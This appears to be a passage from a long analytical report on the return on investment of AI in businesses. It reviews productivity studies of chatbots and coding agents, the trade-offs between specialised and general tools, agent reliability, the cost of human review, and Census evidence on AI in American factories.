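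This is pass-through to wages, not the pass-through that determines a firm's ROI. If workers received 5% of the benefit, the employer might have kept the other 95%, or there might have been little benefit to share. In the Danish data, employers who encouraged chatbots did not cut their wage bills, so they did not profit that way. They might still have produced more with the same staff, but the researchers couldn't test that because their data on firms' finances stopped in 2022.

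In the 2026 paper, 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure time. These results are more encouraging than those from Korea, although people may be reluctant to tell a survey that they used the time to relax.

Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% involved fitting AI into existing work. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work because of chatbots, mostly from watching for and responding to students' use of AI. A firm that adds up the minutes its users save will miss this extra work.

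### What ChatGPT's business records can add

The Danish and British studies cover tools only up to 2024 or early 2025. There is more recent evidence on how much companies use general assistants, but not on what they gain from them. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed records up to March 2026 from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. All its authors were OpenAI staff or paid contractors.

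The amount of text and code that the product generated for customers rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among firms that had already adopted it by June 2025. This is some evidence that workers see a benefit, because companies do not usually expand their use of a tool this much if their staff find it worthless, but the amount of generated text is closer to a measure of input than of results.

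People also used the tool for many kinds of work. In a given week, more than half of active users used it for documentation or technical writing, nearly half for technical digital work, and many for messages, research, planning or legal questions. When use is this varied, a company has no single measure on which to expect a change.

The records also show why it's unwise to compare the profits of firms that use AI with the profits of firms that don't. Among American public companies, the median adopter had revenue of $2.3 billion, against $210 million for the median non-adopter. Firms with higher revenue per employee were more likely to adopt in the following year, even among firms of similar size in the same industry. So if ChatGPT Enterprise customers are more productive than their rivals, much of the difference may have existed before they bought it.

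### Timing programmers with and without AI

Programming should be easier to measure, because programmers work on separate tasks and keep detailed records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers from open-source projects, whose code anyone may use. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

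Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use it, yet after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. This gap between belief and measurement is probably the study's most lasting result, because much other evidence on time savings, including the British and Danish figures, relies on users' own reports.

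The slowdown result is now out of date, because the trial used tools from February to June 2025 and coding agents have improved enormously since then. The programmers were also working on projects they already knew very well. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and published the results the following February (METR, 2026).

| Change in time per task when programmers could use AI | Estimate | Confidence interval |
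|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast, early 2025 | −24% | |
| Programmers' belief after the trial | −20% | |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured from August 2025, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured from August 2025, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates point to a saving, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger.

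The trial ran into trouble because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. They had to submit tasks before they knew whether AI would be allowed, and then do about half of them by hand. Some programmers declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

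A trial can understate the time AI saves if programmers leave out tasks that it would speed up. In an invented example, a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so the true saving is 25%. If the programmer leaves out four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six show a saving of only 8%.

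METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the reluctance worse. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, and had trouble saying how long each had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside re-analysis, deliberately chose assumptions that favoured AI to see how much the missing tasks and people might matter, and estimated a speedup of about 20%.

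METR is considering several other designs. It could run short, intensive trials at higher pay, or give everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more of AI's keenest users might refuse to join.

Programmers who refused to give up AI for $50 an hour evidently value it a great deal, but the first trial showed that people can enjoy a tool that slows them down. Both trials measured only how long tasks took, so neither could show AI's effect on profit.

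### Twice as many code changes

A company can avoid METR's problem by following staff as they take up AI, without asking anyone to stop using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used this approach at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company chose to count merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been added to the main version of a program, normally after colleagues review them. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, so they include coding agents from early 2026.

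The company reached its target in the tenth month.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month (early 2025 and April 2026) | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines of code changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an automated tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Monthly spending on the agent Claude Code per developer (July 2025 and April 2026) | $42 | $856 |

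Not all of the doubling in output came from AI, and AI's share is uncertain. He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers over the same months. They estimate that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods underestimate AI's effect because they attribute the general acceleration of early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI.

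When a company sets a numerical target, its staff may find ways to meet it without doing more work. The researchers found few signs of this. Pull requests grew larger, whereas they would have shrunk if developers had been splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall, and extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

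Much of the burden fell on reviewers. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers did not have to reverse changes more often afterwards, but some consequences of lighter review, such as code that nobody in the company fully understands, could take more than ten months to appear.

At the April 2026 rate, Claude Code cost over $10,000 a year per developer, compared with $360 for an office worker's Copilot licence. It may still be good value. If a developer costs $150,000 a year, extra output worth about 7% of that would cover the bill, before counting the cost of review. The study has no data on sales, customers or how useful the new features were, so it can't show whether the extra output was worth that much. The company had favourable conditions, including unlimited access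 to the tools, and the authors consider its results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A release is a version that its developers consider ready for users, so it is a better measure of output than a pull request. MIT Sloan summarised the results in *AI boosts worker productivity* in September 2026.

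Part of the gap may come from testing and approval, which can delay finished code. Each release may also contain more than it used to, so the 30% may understate the growth in output. These explanations account less well for the downloads. If every developer publishes more software while users have no more time to try it, the extra programs mostly compete with each other. The study did not measure revenue, but a company that sells software should not expect sales to grow as fast as its code output.

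### Two rewrites in 2026

Averages like these can hide very large gains on particular projects. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that converting it to another language, Rust, took 11 days, with one engineer supervising the AI model Claude.

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting subsidiary, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, in the newsletter Engineer's Codex (2026), reports that the rewrite took about three and a half months and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer did most of the work, with a team's support. That engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

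Half a million lines in 11 days is too far above an ordinary pace to be explained by any plausible bias in an estimate. These projects leave little doubt that by mid-2026 agents could do some kinds of programming many times faster than people. Nothing in the METR trial of early 2025 suggested this.

Rewrites suit agents because the old program already defines the right answer, which makes success easy to check. Engineers can give both versions the same input and treat any difference in output as a possible error. They can also run the old version's tests on the new one. An agent can do this itself thousands of times and correct its mistakes without waiting for a person. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a working program, also rejects many kinds of memory error. A new feature has no old version to compare against, and someone first has to work out what customers want. Even for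 rewrites, tests catch only the problems that somebody thought to test for, and they reveal little about how easy the new code will be to maintain.

Both projects used a general model for a single job. Both are also success stories published by companies with an interest in promoting them, since Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun, and GitHub sells Copilot. Companies are less likely to publicise a rewrite that they abandoned.

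The return is harder to work out than the speed. If the rewrite would have taken five engineers, each paid $200,000 a year, one to two years, GitHub spent $120,000 on AI, plus the pay of the people who took part, in place of $1 million to $2 million of work. But the difference is a saving only if GitHub would otherwise have paid for the rewrite. Companies often put off rewrites for years because they cost so much and add nothing customers can see. If GitHub would never have done this one without AI, the benefit is how much more the new version is worth to it than the old one, which can't be worked out from the time and cost of the work.

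## The argument that narrower tools pay better

The Bun and GitHub rewrites each used a general model for one job with a built-in test of success. Advocates of specialised AI claim more broadly that narrow tools usually pay better than general ones. McMillan's *Building the case for specialized AI* is a typical example. It starts from Adam Smith's point that workers produce more when each does one narrow task. It adds that general models have had little data on niche work such as quarrying, that specialised models are often smaller and faster, and that no firm gains an advantage from a tool all its rivals have. McMillan's own company, New Gradient, builds specialised systems. One, which monitors the rock on a quarry's conveyor belts by camera, found hidden downtime of 5% to 10% of operating hours.

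The comparison with Smith's workers is weak. They gained from practice and saved time by not switching tasks, but a language model loses almost no time switching from a contract to a spreadsheet. The case for narrow tools needs more specific premises, and how well they hold depends on what a firm means by "specialised".

### Three meanings of "specialised"

The word can describe a model trained for one field, a product made for one profession (often with a general model inside), or a single-job deployment, meaning any AI that a firm builds into one defined workflow with a known measure of success. One system can be specialised in one of these senses and general in another:

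| | Specialised model | Specialised product | Single-job deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's fraud scorer | Yes | Only if the bank buys it as one | Yes, if it only decides which payments to hold |
| A legal research product running on a general model | No | Yes | Usually not |
| A general chatbot confined to refund requests | No | No | Yes |

The fraud scorer is the easiest case because it can only score payments. But the bank may use the same score both to block payments and to decide which customers to phone, and each use has its own costs and measure of success.

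A legal research product combines a general model with a searchable library of cases and an interface designed for lawyers. Because a lawyer might use it for tasks as different as looking up a filing deadline and drafting an argument, its benefits are about as hard to measure as those of a coding tool.

The refund chatbot runs on a general-purpose model. It is specialised only because of where the firm uses it and what the firm lets it do. Software that accepts refunds only on real orders, up to a fixed sum, limits the chatbot more firmly than written instructions, which a customer can try to get it to ignore.

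Among AI agents, this last arrangement seems to be the usual one. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in regular or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. About 70% relied on giving instructions to an off-the-shelf model rather than retraining one, and 17 of the 20 teams used a closed commercial model. The researchers recruited largely through AI events and their own networks, so the percentages are rough. But they suggest that some advocates of specialised AI and some advocates of general models would build the same system.

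### Reliability on narrow tasks

The argument has five premises. A tool can be more reliable on a narrow task, and its output takes less work to check. The firm already knows what the task used to cost, so it has a baseline. The tool has to connect to fewer other systems, and it can run on a smaller, cheaper model. In the ROI formula, reliability and easier checking raise the benefit, while easier integration and a smaller model lower the cost. The baseline helps the firm measure the return but doesn't change it.

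Some evidence suggests that AI is more reliable on structured work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. One simulated an airline's customer service desk, with refunds, bookings and cancellations. The other involved open-ended jobs such as browsing the web and working with files. The paper's reliability score combines consistent results, resistance to small changes in wording or tools, and realistic confidence. Over that period, the score rose moderately on customer service and hardly at all on the open-ended jobs. The difference in structure may explain this, but the two sets also differ in other ways, such as difficulty.

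Even on structured work, the agents made wrong charges and refunds. These were the most common violation for every model, which is a concern for any business planning a refund chatbot. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Customers will ask for a refund in thousands of ways, so a chatbot that only handles refunds may still have to deal with widely varied requests.

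Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and consistency is one part of the score. But a model gets full marks for consistency whether it always succeeds at a task or always fails, so this result is not a reason to expect more correct answers from a small model.

AI models can also be unreliable on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used the results to estimate how often it would get all 16 answers right if it tried each variant in a group four times.

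The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right for only 86% of the groups. Small gaps in accuracy between models became large gaps in consistency, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 7 points on a single try and by 29 on all 16. A product demonstration usually shows a single try, but a firm that handles a thousand requests a day needs the tool to be right every time.

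On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. A firm can find a consistent failure by trying each typical request once, but that test can miss an occasional failure, which a customer may later encounter.

A firm should expect fewer errors on everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, which matters less for a chatbot that reads typed requests than for one that inspects photographs of damaged goods. People also made mistakes, getting 91% of the original questions right on one attempt, and nobody tested whether they would give the same answer four times.

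Firms also need some narrow tools to be more reliable than general assistants. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work before it takes effect. Nobody checks the decisions of a refund chatbot that pays customers directly. Narrowing a tool's job may make it more reliable, but still not reliable enough to work unattended.

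### How errors build up over many steps

A long job gives an agent more chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability p, and a single error ruins the job, the chance of completing N steps is p^N.

| Reliability per step | Success over 5 steps | Over 10 steps | Over 20 steps | Steps at which success drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 69 |
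| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 693 |

A 20-step job succeeds 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, but only 36% if each step is 95% reliable. This is a good reason to keep jobs short, and many builders do. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

The same formula can also support the case for better general models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the jobs a model can finish. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets a model finish jobs ten times as long at the same 50% success rate.

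The calculation depends on two assumptions that are often false. One is that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. In Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had been independent and evenly spread, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of the groups. It got them all right in 92%, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. A firm that can recognise the tasks its model nearly always gets wrong can give them to a person, and the remaining work will succeed more often than the formula predicts.

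Dependence can also make errors more frequent. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem, so it should matter less with recent systems.

The other assumption is that nobody corrects an error. If a check after each step repairs four out of five errors, reliability per step rises from 95% to 99%, and success over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly richer model, in which an error does not ruin the job at once. At each step, an agent has a 3% chance of making an error, and an agent with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of failing for good. About 10% of jobs then survive 100 steps. If the agent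 also has a 25% chance at each step of recovering from an error, about 60% survive. These percentages are illustrative rather than measured.

Agents can't always manage that recovery alone. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that models checking their own reasoning without outside feedback do not reliably become more accurate and sometimes become less so. Some of that evidence concerns models as old as GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of older multi-agent systems, using an AI model to annotate them. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the job failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The study covered only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover.

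This suggests that making the results easier to check is a better reason to narrow a job than reducing the number of steps. In a refund workflow, ordinary software can compare the proposed refund with what the customer paid and reject anything larger, whether or not the model detects its mistake. The rewrites of Bun and GitHub's agent software suggest that a long job with a good test can be safer than a short job without one.

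### The cost of checking

When no automatic test exists, a person has to check the output, and that can use up all the time the AI saves. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand, and someone has to redo 20% of the AI's drafts from scratch. The expected time per task is:

expected time = checking time + (share redone × time by hand)

If checking takes 10 minutes, the total is 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 minutes, about half the original time. If checking takes 25 minutes, the total is 31 minutes, and the firm would have been better off without the AI. The AI saves time only if checking takes less than 24 minutes. The calculation leaves out the time spent instructing the AI and the cost of errors that the checker misses. Those errors can be serious. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent missed defects but were confident in their checks.

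Narrowing a task helps if it makes the AI's output quicker to check. A clerk can compare a refund with an order in seconds. Some narrow tasks are still slow to check because the checker has to repeat most of the work. To check a legal citation properly, someone has to read the case and decide whether it supports the argument. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes a study in which AI models answered patent law questions from a single casebook, a very narrow task for legal research. Legal experts took longer to review the answers than they would have needed to write correct ones themselves.

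A firm can also save time by checking only the drafts that the system flags as doubtful. In the 25-minute example, suppose it flags 40% of drafts, including all the bad ones. The expected time is then 0.4 × 25 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 minutes, the same as with the 10-minute check, though the saving depends on the accuracy of the flags.

Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need quite different amounts of human review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as checking whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and the researchers looked for the rule that would reach a target accuracy while sending the fewest cases to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% on new cases, clinicians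 had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's work but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

The narrow job helped because it came with hundreds of cases with known answers, which could be used to choose a review rule and then test it. A firm could hardly assemble such a set for everything its staff ask a general assistant to do. But the systems were doing the same job, so the gap in review work came from differences between them. A narrow deployment can still be expensive to check if its model signals doubt poorly.

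### Baselines, integration and running costs

A firm usually knows how many requests its refund desk handles, how long each one takes and what the staff cost, so it can work out the return on AI there far more easily than the return on an assistant given to everybody. But a return that is easy to measure may still be small. A refund desk with six staff at $80,000 each costs $480,000 a year, and a chatbot that replaces their work can't save more than that in labour. The assistant in the earlier worked example saved time worth $2.4 million, although much of that might never become profit.

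Firms may also choose narrow jobs because the results are easy to count. Of the agent builders Pan and colleagues surveyed, 72% said they wanted to reduce hours of human work and only 12% to reduce risk. Narrow jobs aren't always measured carefully, either. Three-quarters of teams had no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions with live users.

Narrower tools need less integration only when compared with broader systems that also have to be integrated. A refund chatbot needs access to orders and payments, while an agent running a whole customer service department needs access to far more. But a general chatbot may need no connection to company systems, which is probably one reason pilots of general chatbots led to implementation more often than pilots of specialised tools in the study behind the 95% claim.

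Integration work also continues after launch. Hasan and colleagues report that Bank of America's data scientists had made more than 50,000 updates to Erica, its customer assistant. A narrow agent built on someone else's model can break when a new version of the model arrives, because the team has fitted the agent's instructions and tests to the old version's behaviour. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed was running old models alongside new ones for this reason.

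A small model usually costs less to run than a large one, but the saving matters only if running costs are large relative to the value of the work. The teams in the interviews said these costs were negligible compared with the pay of the doctors and engineers their agents assisted. The saving matters more to a bank that scores millions of payments a day and earns very little on each.

### Generality, accuracy and simplicity

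Hasan and colleagues theorise that these costs keep reappearing because any model has to trade off generality, accuracy and simplicity. Generality is the range of tasks the model can handle, accuracy is how closely its output matches reality, and simplicity is how easy the system is to use, build and maintain. They take the idea from the psychologist Warren Thorngate, who argued in 1976 that no theory of social behaviour could be general, accurate and simple at once.

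A fraud or credit model is accurate within its task and easy for staff to use, but useless for anything else. A chatbot based on a large language model handles almost any subject, is often right and requires only typing, but according to Hasan and colleagues, the complexity has moved from the user to the organisation. Engineers connect the chatbot to company documents, lawyers review what it may say, and someone tests it after each update.

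They draw the trade-off with a formula, in which A is accuracy, G is generality and S is simplicity:

S = 1 − (A^α + G^α)^β

The constants α and β set the shape of the curve. If α is 2 and β is 1, the formula becomes A² + G² = 1 − S. On a scale from 0 to 1, a system with a simplicity of 0.5 and a generality of 0.1 can reach an accuracy of 0.7. Raising its generality to 0.5 lowers its accuracy to 0.5. But if the firm accepts more hidden complexity, lowering simplicity to 0.2, the system can keep a generality of 0.5 and reach an accuracy of about 0.74.

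The formula illustrates the argument, but nobody has fitted it to data. It would also be hard to prove wrong. When a new model is both more general and more accurate than the last, a defender of the theory can always say that the model's hidden complexity must have risen. That will often be true, but the supplier may handle most of the extra complexity and spread its cost over millions of customers. The trade-off matters to a buyer only where the complexity makes work for its staff or raises its bill.

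Hasan and colleagues also argue that general language models face an "accuracy ceiling", but their evidence is out of date. They cited models' trouble with formal proofs and long chains of logic in 2024 and 2025. Kelly and colleagues note that AI has since contributed to computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. They also found that general models were inconsistent on easy questions, which is better evidence that generality still makes models less reliable, although specialised models were not tested on the same exam.

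### The case for general models

Suppliers improve general models quickly, so a specialised model can lose its advantage before it has paid for itself. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, mainly on its own financial data. It did better on financial tasks than OpenAI's general model GPT-3, but OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, outperformed it on specialised financial tasks. Hasan and colleagues add that narrowing a general model is fairly easy and requires only giving it documents or some further training. Widening a specialised one is much harder, because it tends to lose old skills as it learns new ones.

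General models can also now do some work that used to require a specialised one. A retailer that wanted to find product reviews that suggest improvements once had to pay people to label thousands of reviews and then train a model on them. MIT Sloan Management Review now recommends trying a general language model first whenever the text and the labels are in everyday language. For data in rows and columns, such as payment records, it recommends traditional machine learning, which is quicker to set up and can be more accurate than newer methods. The argument for specialised models is therefore strongest for predictive AI and much weaker for generative AI, unless a firm has unusual data, strict privacy rules or very high volumes.

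A general tool can also spread its fixed costs over many small tasks. Suppose a firm has 40 tasks, each using $50,000 of staff time a year. A dedicated tool would halve the time spent on one task, saving $25,000, but would cost $30,000 a year to build and maintain. Building all 40 tools would therefore lose $200,000 a year. A general assistant that saved only a tenth of the time on each task would save $200,000 in total, and licences for 200 people at $360 each would cost $72,000. The assistant would be the better purchase despite saving less time on every task, provided that at least 36% of its savings became profit, before counting training costs.

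The result reverses if the firm has one large task instead. If that task uses $500,000 of staff time a year, the dedicated tool still costs $30,000 but saves $250,000, while the assistant saves $50,000. Narrow tools therefore suit firms whose work is concentrated in a few big, repetitive jobs. McMillan's quarry is a good example, because a few percent more crusher time is worth a great deal there.

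Exceptions limit how much work a narrow tool can save. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund requests a month, of which 800 are simple and take five minutes each. The other 200 involve complications such as gifts, split payments or missing parcels, and take 20 minutes each. A tool that handles every simple request covers 80% of the total but removes only half of the work. A general model can at least attempt the rest, although its mistakes are likely to be most frequent and expensive in unusual cases.

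McMillan's point about competitive advantage applies only to some specialised tools. Every law firm can buy the same legal research product, so buying it gives a firm no more of a lead than buying a chatbot would. A system that learns from data the firm's rivals don't have might give the firm a lead.

A firm can avoid some of these problems by using one general model for several single-job deployments. It then benefits when the supplier improves the model, and can still give each job its own limits, tests and baseline. But a firm with 40 such deployments still has to retest all 40 each time the supplier replaces the model.

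## Returns from predictive and rule-based systems

Firms used narrow AI long before they could buy a general assistant, so its record can help test the claim that narrow tools pay better. Predictive AI is usually specialised in both its model and its deployment, while rule-based automation is usually specialised only in its deployment. Executives value both kinds of system far more than generative AI, but the studies that measured productivity or costs found less favourable results.

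### What executives value most

The Return on AI Institute, founded by the business professor Thomas Davenport and the executive Laks Srinivasan, asked 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries which type of AI was most valuable to their organisation. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *7 Factors That Drive Returns on AI Investments*, date the survey to late 2025 and early 2026. ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven't Realized Yet* gives the answers:

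| Most valuable type of AI | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Analytical (predictive) | 50% |
| Rule-based | 40% |
| Generative | 9% |
| Agentic | 2% |

The ranking fits the Boston Consulting Group survey, in which most of the applications respondents named were predictive. But executives were judging total value rather than return. Suppose a bank's fraud model prevents $10 million of losses a year and costs $4 million, while a drafting tool saves $600,000 and costs $200,000. The fraud model is more valuable, but its ROI is 150%, lower than the drafting tool's 200%.

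Firms had also been using the older systems for much longer. In Srinivasan's *Enterprises Spend Big On GenAI But Can't Prove it's Working*, the institute's co-founder writes that analytical AI has run credit models, demand forecasts and fraud detection for decades. ChatGPT was about three years old when the executives answered. A firm could hardly have moved as much of its business onto generative AI in that time as it already had onto forecasting and scoring.

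Generative AI may also have scored badly because its benefits are hard to see. In the same survey, 44% of executives called it the hardest type of AI to measure. Srinivasan blames companies for giving everyone access without first defining success. This difficulty probably explains some of the gap between 50% and 9%, although nobody can tell how much.

Scaled Agile, which sponsors the institute, sells training and a method for organising work. It has no obvious reason to prefer fraud models to chatbots, so its sponsorship probably did not affect the ranking. It has more to gain from another of the survey's conclusions, that companies do better when they train staff and measure results. Of the organisations that formally reported AI's value to leaders or outsiders, 85% said they got a great deal of value from it, compared with 18% of those that put AI into production without assessing the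 outcome. But companies with good results have more reason to report them, so this difference does not show that measuring creates value.

### Failed systems drop out of the surveys

A survey of the AI that firms use today misses the systems they have already shut down. This matters most for the oldest technologies, because firms have had the most time to drop what didn't work.

Suppose a bank starts 20 predictive projects over 15 years, at $1 million each. Five succeed and bring in $3 million each. The other 15 bring in nothing, and the bank closes them. An executive who looks only at the systems still running sees $15 million of benefits for $5 million of spending, an ROI of 200%. Across all 20 projects, the bank spends $20 million to get $15 million, an ROI of minus 25%.

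Many of the bank's generative projects, by contrast, would be only a year or two old, and the weak ones might still be running. The executive would then compare the best of the older projects with nearly all of the newer ones. IBM no longer sells Watson for Oncology, a narrow system for recommending cancer treatments, so it would count against predictive AI only if someone remembered to include it. Published success stories are biased in the same way. Readers can learn little about companies whose software robots failed from O2's return of at least 650% on its own.

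The bias matters less when other firms have already solved the problem. A bank that installs an ordinary fraud scorer today can reasonably expect a return close to the survivors', because other banks have paid for the failures. A manufacturer that tries prediction on a problem nobody has solved should expect a return closer to that on all 20 projects.

### AI in American factories

One way to reduce this bias is to study businesses whether or not their AI worked. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with U.S. Census Bureau data, mainly from a mandatory survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants for 2021. It also follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and tracks growth up to 2021.

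The data predate ChatGPT and cover AI for tasks such as quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting. About 23% of plants used any AI. Managers reported how much they relied on AI in each of six business functions, and whether they used technologies such as machine vision. The researchers turned each answer into a yes or no, put all the answers on a common scale and added them up into an index of AI use. They expressed differences between plants in standard deviations, a measure of how widely plants vary.

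The researchers estimated the effect on total factor productivity (TFP) in several ways.

| Comparison | Outcome | Difference for each standard deviation of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | TFP | −1.33% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | TFP | −1.9% |
| Marginal adopters in 2021 | TFP | −44% |
| Firms with more AI in 2017, growth to 2021 | Sales | +0.5% |

Before adjustment, plants with more AI had about 10% more value added (sales minus the cost of materials and other purchases) for each standard deviation of AI use. That advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for size and industry, and it became a 1.33% loss once they also adjusted for management, staff education and equipment. For a plant with $20 million of value added, that loss is $266,000 a year.

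McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. It therefore seems unlikely that the pattern arose merely because struggling plants turned to AI for help. The comparison of the same firms over time also points to a loss, and it removes the effect of constant differences between firms.

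### Why the 44% loss applies to few plants

The 44% figure comes from a different method. The researchers looked for an instrumental variable, something that affects how much AI a plant uses but has no other effect on its productivity. They chose whether the manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants whose managers did not name it used slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations, and had lower labour productivity, by 0.064 on a logarithmic scale. If AI use is the only reason for the second difference, dividing it by the first gives the effect of a full standard deviation:

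effect of AI = −0.064 / 0.083 ≈ −0.77

The same method gives −0.587 for TFP, which converts to a fall of 44%, since e^(−0.587) − 1 = −0.44.

This estimate reflects only the plants whose AI use depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample. Some plants expect so much from AI that they would hire the experts they lack, and others would not use AI even with experts on site. The instrument does not change either group's behaviour, so neither affects the estimate. The plants that did affect it were less digitised than average and less likely to share a site with their firm's headquarters, so they probably had worse data and less support.

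The estimate is also fragile. The instrument shifted AI use by only a twelfth of a standard deviation, and the method scales that difference up twelvefold, along with any error in it. One possible source of error is that managers who complain about missing AI expertise may have looked into AI seriously, and may run better plants for other reasons. McElheran and colleagues tested for this in two groups where expertise made no clear difference to AI use: workshops that make varied products to order, and firms with a single plant. Expertise had no clear link with productivity in these groups either, which makes this error less likely but does not rule it out.

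Taken literally, the same method implies a loss of about $11 million per plant for each standard deviation increase in AI use, which is roughly an average plant's entire profit. The researchers present these results as evidence about an important minority of adopters and do not claim that they apply to manufacturers in general. A manufacturer deciding whether to buy AI should give more weight to the losses of 1% to 2%.

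### Slow recovery and lost routines

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. For each additional standard deviation of AI use, sales grew by an extra 0.5% and employment by an extra 0.8%. The productivity J-curve is an initial loss followed by faster growth.

The recovery was small, however. Between 2012 and 2017, greater AI use was associated with a 2.6% fall in sales at the same firms, and the next four years reversed less than a fifth of that decline. This comparison is rough because the two estimates adjust for different factors. The growth figures also exclude firms that closed before 2021, and McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that long-term results could be less favourable than their estimates for reasons like this.

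Younger firms did much better. In the data for 2012 to 2017, the estimated effect of one standard deviation of AI use on productivity depends on the firm's age:

effect ≈ 0.079 − 0.031 × ln(age in years)

This gives a gain of about 1% for a firm aged ten and a loss of about 4% for a firm aged fifty, with break-even at around 13 years. The average firm in the data was 25 years old.

Older plants may have lost more because AI displaced routines that had worked. In estimates using the same instrument, plants over 25 years old gave up some of their structured management practices as they took up AI. Ordinary workers became less likely to review performance figures or know the production targets. Workers are often the first to notice a fault, so a plant that stops sharing this information with them may take longer to fix problems.

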